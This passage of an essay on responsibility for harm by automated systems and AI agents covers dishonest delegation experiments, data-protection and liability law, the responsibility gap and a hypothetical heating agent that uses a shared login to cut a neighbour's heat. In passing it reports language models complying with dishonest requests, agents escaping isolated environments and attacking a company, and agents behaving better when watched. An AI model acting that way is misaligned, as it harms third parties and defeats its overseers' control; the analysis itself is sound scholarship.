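The manager who sets a goal may also find it easier to permit something she would never do herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled it ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

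The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the task to a machine. One machine group wrote rules for which number to report for each roll. A second group chose the machine's training data from three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The third group chose a goal for the machine on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups report the rolls themselves instead. About half chose to delegate, and the results below for that experiment's machine groups cover only the people who did.

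| How people reported | Honest, both experiments | 95% range, first experiment | 95% range, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose the training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what that means. But honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. This fall suggests that handing the task to a machine may make cheating easier even when the instructions are clear.

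The results were almost the same in the first experiment, where participants had no choice about delegating, so the effect there cannot be explained by less honest people choosing to delegate. A more serious doubt is whether everyone who turned the dial saw it as a request to lie. The results held when the researchers relabelled the dial, but that does not fully settle what people had in mind. The stakes were also tiny and nobody faced punishment, so the difference between the methods matters more than the exact percentages, and we should not expect 85% of managers to cheat.

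These two experiments used simple machine agents. In later ones, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human agents. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, about the same share as among people who wrote explicit rules, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. The agents differed more in whether they complied. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests, compared with 42% for people. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

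A warning reduced the models' compliance, and it worked best when it explicitly prohibited the particular lie and came at the end of the user's instructions. Appeals to fairness and integrity were less effective. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently, but the main finding about people does not depend on the models.

The results matter for any official who configures a system with a vague goal. A manager who tells software to "recover as much as possible" has not told it to invent debts. If she were accountable only for wrongs she specifically ordered, she would benefit from staying vague. It would be fairer to ask what someone in her position should have expected the software to do with that goal, and what limits she set on it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction.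 They also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could help investigators.

### Where does the law put the duty?

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Green objects that an organisation might escape the rule by adding an official who approves everything.

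In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed her a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, had officially decided nothing.

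In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible account of how a company used their data to reach the result. A regulator or court must weigh any claim that this would reveal trade secrets. Under the SCHUFA ruling, however, if a lender's staff actually use their own judgement, the score is no longer a decision and the agency's duties shrink. Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword it as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed.

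The EU's AI Act divides the duties between developers and deployers in advance. Its "high-risk" uses include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's mention of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to do it. A deployer that puts a system to a new high-risk use also takes on the developer's duties.

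Most of those duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a job applicant in the EU rejected by a hiring model has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

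In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination by software that employers use. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs through it. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. As Mobley described it, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday denies that it makes hiring decisions, and neither ruling decided whether its software discriminates.

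The judge's reasoning would apply more easily to vendors like pymetrics than to a vendor whose program only enforced a cut-off chosen by the employer. That distinction seems right when the employer understood the rule it set. But a simple rule can exclude as many people as a complicated model, and an employer may never have thought about a rule the vendor supplied as a default.

Australian social security law has long treated a decision made by the department's software as a decision of the department's head. That makes the head formally responsible, but it did not prevent Robodebt. A newer rule in the Privacy Act applies from 10 December 2026. It covers organisations that have "arranged for" a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. If the decision could significantly affect someone, the organisation's privacy policy must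 describe the kinds of decisions involved and the personal information the program uses. The wording fits the view that people configure these systems, and an organisation would find it difficult to avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. But the policy only has to give a general description, so a claimant won't learn from it why her own payment stopped.

Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, a company that uses automated software to screen applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep data from such software, and any data used to customise it, for four years. The state's privacy regulations, which businesses must comply with by 1 January 2027, cover automated technology used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses must tell people before using it, explain how they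 used it if asked and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

A business falls outside the privacy regulations' rules on automated decisions if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is a much better test than whether someone signed off on the decision. But it doesn't require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment could have met all three conditions while following a discriminatory AI.

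### Would it help to record who chose each setting?

If harm comes from settings, an organisation could record who chose each one and make that person answer for it. *Beyond accuracy* similarly recommends that suppliers and public bodies record who justifies an assessment in public services, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The welfare office might record that its fraud manager moved the cut-off from 2% to 3% on 4 March, expecting 10,000 more investigations. It might add that a trial suggested 4,000 of them would concern honest people, and that she would reverse the change if more than a fifth of appeals succeeded.

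A record like this would make it harder to dismiss those 4,000 cases as unavoidable errors. It would protect the caseworker, because an investigator could see that she had not chosen the cut-off. It would also discourage vague goals if the manager had to write down how she expected the software to meet them. Green proposes going further by requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

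Records have practical limits. Six months of logs, the AI Act's minimum for deployers, would be of little use in a case like Robodebt, whose victims were still settling claims more than six years after income averaging ended. Some harmful settings are defaults that nobody remembers choosing. Even *Beyond accuracy*, which compares configurations of a single model, kept its labels and scores for only eight of the original 17 configurations. A manager could also tell a junior analyst to sign the entry, creating another moral crumple zone.

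Vendors will often object that a full record would reveal their trade secrets. Loi and Spielkamp offer a partial solution by distinguishing accountability directly to the public from accountability through auditors who act on its behalf. An auditor could inspect the confidential settings and publish a judgement about them. That would help only if the auditor had a right to see everything important and someone was required to act on the findings.

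Responsibility is hardest to assign when the vendor, the deployer and the legislature each choose part of the system. Suppose the vendor's model wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants, and its manual tells customers to check every flag. The welfare office is short of staff and checks one in ten. A statute requires the office to stop payments as soon as the software flags a claim. About 8,800 honest people then lose their income without anyone looking at their files. The vendor can point to its manual, the office to its budget and the statute, and the legislature to its assumption that officials would check. A perfect record would show who made each choice, but no single choice caused the harm alone.

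One answer is to make the deployer responsible for the whole system, since it put the parts together and can stop using them. Claimants would have one body to complain to, and the deployer could seek compensation from the vendor if the model was worse than promised. This works less well for a small employer that must accept a large vendor's terms and cannot inspect the model, which is a good reason to let people like Mobley sue the vendor too.

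Neither compensation from agencies nor a log of their choices addresses the legislature's part in the harm. A court can order an agency to pay, but it usually cannot penalise legislators for passing a harsh law. While Dutch courts were upholding the tax authority's ruinous recoveries of childcare benefits, a complete log of the authority's choices would have recorded those recoveries as lawful.

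## When the system chooses its own actions, who should answer for the harm?

A record of who chose each setting is less useful when an agent chooses the harmful step itself. Suppose a property company tells an agent to reduce the heating bill for its block of flats and gives it a login to the heating controls. The block shares a boiler with the neighbouring building, and the same login controls the heating there. On a freezing night the agent turns off the neighbours' heating. A pipe bursts and floods a flat next door, doing $100,000 of damage. The flat's owner has no contract with the property company or with the developer that sold the agent.

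The company gave the agent lawful access and a reasonable goal, and nobody told it to touch the building next door. The agent chose its own means, but it was still pursuing the company's goal. The building's owner wants somebody to pay for the repairs. She may also want to know who is to blame, which is a separate and perhaps harder question.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With the step about the machine itself spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

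1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee, at least roughly, how it will behave.
2. A learning machine develops rules that its developer did not write, so the developer cannot foresee its behaviour.
3. The operator did not write the rules either, and cannot control a machine that acts without waiting for approval.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible.
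5. When such a machine does harm, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society could either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the older practice that he expected to break down. When a tool works to its specification, we usually hold the operator responsible, and when it doesn't, we may hold the manufacturer responsible. If a driver hits someone, the driver is at fault if the car was sound, but the manufacturer is at fault if the brakes were badly fitted. The heating agent fits neither description well, because the company was not operating it that night as a driver operates a car, and the developer never specified how it should cut a bill.

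Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict its choices, or the commanding officer, who could not control them. He also thought punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

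Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning during use. Most agents on sale today don't retrain themselves as they work, so a developer can at least test the model its customers will use. But tests cover only a tiny share of the situations an agent will encounter, and nobody at the developer knew about the shared boiler.

### Is there really a gap?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object that talk of autonomy hides the people involved. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of overlooking everyone who designs, installs and runs a system. They later analysed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected that the car was being tested. The software was essential to the fraud, but the intentions belonged to people. In the case of the flooded flat, the same approach would start with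 whoever issued the login.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that no people were involved. It is less effective against Matthias, who accepted that people build and use these machines but denied that they could foresee enough of what the machines would do. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the property company did not know what its software would do.

Foresight comes in degrees, however. The company could have predicted that an agent told to cut a bill might use any control it could reach, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would turn off this neighbour's heating on this night. If foreseeing the general risk is enough for responsibility, the gap shrinks to cases in which even the general kind of harm would have surprised a careful person.

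Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of entity, including machines. We can demand an explanation from someone, or expect them to put things right, even when blaming them would be unfair. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges people who worry about the gap to say exactly when it opens and why it would matter. He doubts that its consequences would be as bad as they fear. Tigard seems right that the company owes the flat's owner an explanation whether or not it did wrong. But she might reasonably feel that an explanation and an apology from a company that did nothing wrong are not what people usually mean by holding someone responsible.

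The law has never required as much foresight as Matthias's argument does. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the judges allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. Employers also pay for many of their employees' mistakes without having chosen or predicted them. So whether a gap in moral responsibility leaves a victim without compensation depends on the liability rule.

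### Do people blame companies less when a machine seems autonomous?

Experiments suggest that autonomy can shift blame, though not always towards the machine. Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested this with a robot in *Who Should I Blame?* (2006). People gave the robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave themselves and other participants less. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed other participants less but did not blame the robot any less.

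In eight studies published in 2023, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues compared people's reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by an algorithm and by a person. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. The studies did not vary how autonomous the algorithm was, so people may treat the owner of a human-configured system as leniently as the owner of an agent.

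Edmond Awad and colleagues found a different pattern for cars in 2020, when they asked people about fatal accidents in which a person and an automated system shared control. If only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. This fits Elish's account of the operator as a "moral crumple zone".

Together, these results suggest that someone working beside a machine may get too much blame while a more distant company gets too little. But most participants were judging invented stories. A jury would hear days of evidence, and lawyers would spend much of that time arguing over who was to blame.

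### California's ban on blaming the AI

California no longer lets defendants in civil cases avoid liability simply by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's commentary, the rule covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product. That business cannot use the defense even if it had little idea how the model worked.

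The property company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that its conduct did not cause the flood, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was more at fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, reports that business groups feared it would stop defendants from presenting evidence on these points. The final text explicitly allows such evidence.

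That leaves much of the responsibility gap open. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Under the final law, a company can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent's action. The property company might find this easier to argue than OpenAI would, because alerts preceded the Hugging Face breach.

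AB 316 may also have changed little in practice. The Assembly committee thought the barred defence had probably never been used in California and would probably have failed. Supporters replied that victims should not have to wait decades for courts to settle the point. They noted that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

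The closest thing to a real example is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including fees.

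In the passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the tribunal says the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The airline is famous for making this argument, but the passage gives only the tribunal's summary of it. The tribunal rejected the idea because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Moffatt's case is a limited guide to agents, because the chatbot misstated its owner's policy, an error any company could foresee, and took no action outside the conversation.

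### Who pays for the flooded flat?

The answer depends mainly on whether the company was careless. In one hypothetical case, it could easily have given the agent a login for its own building only. In another, it had no such option, and everyone took reasonable care.

| Rule | What the flat's owner must prove | If the company was careless | If everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused foreseeable harm | The company pays | The owner bears the loss |
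| Strict liability for users of agents | The agent caused the damage | The company pays | The company pays |
| Agency law, extended to AI | The agent behaved badly while doing the company's work | The company pays | The company pays |
| EU product liability | A defect in the agent caused the damage | The developer pays if the agent was defective | The developer pays if the agent was defective |
| Legal personhood for the agent | The agent behaved badly and caused the damage | The agent's fund pays, up to its limit | The agent's fund pays, up to its limit |

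These rules can overlap. A careless developer could be liable for negligence too, and the owner's insurer might pay her first and then sue the company.

Negligence law encourages companies to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. If the chance of such a flood is 2% a year, the expected damage is $2,000 a year. A separate login that costs $500 a year and removes nearly all the risk is worth buying, so a company that doesn't buy it is careless and has to pay for the damage if a flood happens.

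Now suppose the only effective precaution is to employ someone to watch the agent, at $5,000 a year. That is more than the neighbours' expected loss of $2,000 a year, so the company isn't negligent if it doesn't hire anyone. If the agent saves it $1,500 a year, the company will keep using it, even though the neighbours lose more than that. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the company would have to pay the $2,000 itself and would do better to switch the agent off. Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence liability makes people careful, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to do the risky thing at all.

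The case for strict liability is weaker when an agent benefits people who don't pay for it. A hospital's scheduling agent might prevent far more harm than it causes, yet the hospital would pay for all the harm and collect little of the benefit. The law reserves strict liability for a few areas, such as defective products, dangerous animals and unusually dangerous activities. Agents vary so much in what they can do that applying strict liability to all of them would probably be too harsh for some. Strict liability makes more sense for agents that can do serious damage to strangers.

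### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of her work, even if it chose and supervised her carefully. Courts often treat an employee who disobeyed instructions as still doing her job if she was trying to serve the employer. If a caretaker turned off the neighbours' heating to save the company money, the company would probably have to pay for the harm.

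If this rule were extended to AI, a company's liability would depend on whether its agent was pursuing the aim the company gave it, whatever means the agent chose. The company would pay for the harm the heating agent caused because the agent was trying to cut the bill, as the company had asked. If the agent had instead used the building's computers to run copies of itself, the company could argue that the agent had abandoned its work. The Assembly committee asks whether owners of "rogue" AI will try this argument. AB 316 probably stops them in California, since the argument amounts to saying that the AI acted on its own. Elsewhere, the rule could protect companies in the cases people fear most, when an AI pursues its own aims.

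Software is not a legal agent in the ordinary sense, because an agent has to be a person, which can include a company. In the Workday case, the alleged agent was the vendor. Someone would also have to decide what counts as bad behaviour by software that may have no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging that behaviour by objective standards. We can ask what a reasonable person would have done with the same controls, which would not include turning off a stranger's heating on a freezing night.

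In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds agency law more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. Principals normally control their agents by rewarding, watching and punishing them. The threat of dismissal does not deter an AI agent, which may also act too fast for anyone to watch and can make decisions that nobody can interpret. Liability can still influence the company behind the agent, which wants to avoid losing money.

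It may matter little to the flat's owner that the agent went beyond its task. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, explain that the US Supreme Court has narrowed the main computer-fraud statute, so that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that they are not entitled to enter. The company could argue that its login was valid for the shared system, so the agent only misused access that it had. In a current dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, however, a court is moving towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. Under that test, the property company's login would not be enough if the system's operator had forbidden agents. Neither test deals with the damage to the flat, so the owner would do better to sue over the water damage than over the agent's access.

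### Europe's rules

European law is about to put more of the cost on developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The owner would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the flood, but not that the developer was careless. An agent is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.

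The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A developer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although states may remove that defence. Developers will probably use this defence more often if agents become less predictable.

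Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for business. The flat's owner qualifies because the flat is a home, but a company in Hugging Face's position would not. The directive also places duties mainly on those who make or supply a product, so it does little about the property company's part in the harm.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue whoever was at fault, including deployers. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A claim against the property company would therefore depend on each country's fault rules.

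The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and doesn't provide compensation for it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act fits agents poorly because it treats AI as a fixed product with a known purpose. Whether the Act's "high-risk" duties apply often depends on a system's intended use, and a general-purpose agent may have no single intended use. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly solve this by treating such a system as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses, which would take more than a disclaimer in the terms of service.

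Other problems remain even if an agent is high-risk. The Act requires accuracy, which is easy to test in a credit score but hard to define for an open-ended task. The heating agent did cut the bill, so it could count as accurate despite the flood. Gardhouse and colleagues also find no clear duty on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that developers recommend. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and it can't undo damage such as a flood. Finally, the firm that made the heating controls might have no direct duties under the Act, because it built a tool the agent used, not the agent itself.

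They analyzed the law as written. Since the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, regulators and courts may still interpret them more strictly. For example, a court could decide that a deployer's duty to follow the developer's instructions includes carrying out the recommended oversight.

### Could the agent pay for itself?

All of these rules work only if there is a person or company to sue. Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, worry about cases where there is neither. An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died. An owner could also use shell companies to hide their identity. Even an owner who is easy to find might avoid liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

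One proposal is to treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. An agent could make contracts and pay damages without having a right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious. The model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or unknown. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. For agents with known owners, the proposal suggests compulsory capital or insurance. It compares this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with, which also limited the owner's liability.

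That limit is the weak point. If the heating agent's fund held $25,000 and the owner of the flat could claim nothing else, she would recover a quarter of her loss. The property company's expected cost would fall from $2,000 a year to $500, less than the $1,500 the agent saves it, so the company would keep the agent running. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that legal personhood for AI could let the people who profit from it avoid paying for the harm.

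The fund would be more useful as a guarantee on top of the owner's liability. Victims could claim from it quickly and then sue the owner for the rest. If an agent's owner had disappeared, even a small fund would be better than nothing, but someone would have to make the agent pay into it while that was still possible. Companies that host agents are the obvious candidates, because they can refuse service to an agent without cover.

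### Limiting autonomy in advance

Another approach is to prevent harm by limiting what an agent may do. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest of their five levels of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent, with evidence that it stays at or below that level, to an independent body that would run its own tests. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the property company's agent had a certificate for a single building, connecting the agent to a shared boiler would require a new certificate.

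Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first testing it without human help, then adding help until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether it will stop when it should. The heating agent might need no help to cut a bill and still turn off the wrong radiators. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents may also behave better when they expect someone to be watching.

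A certificate could affect who pays for the flat. A court might treat running an agent outside the terms of its certificate as evidence of carelessness. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed to protect companies with a presumption against liability for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. That would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, and the victim would have to overcome the presumption.

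The most cautious proposal is not to build fully autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. The paper reviewed research and products and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, but it did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and their two colleagues all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

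If a ban worked, it would leave fewer harms to compensate, but people would lose whatever good those agents could have done. It would also be hard to decide which agents to ban. Coding agents already write and run programs, so the ban would depend on what counts as a constraint and whether it holds. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of the isolated environments it had put them in.

The ban would not cover the heating agent, which wrote no code and only used controls that its login gave it access to. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it is a "multi-step agent", which decides what to do and when, while people decide which functions it has. The property company had given it a function it should not have had.
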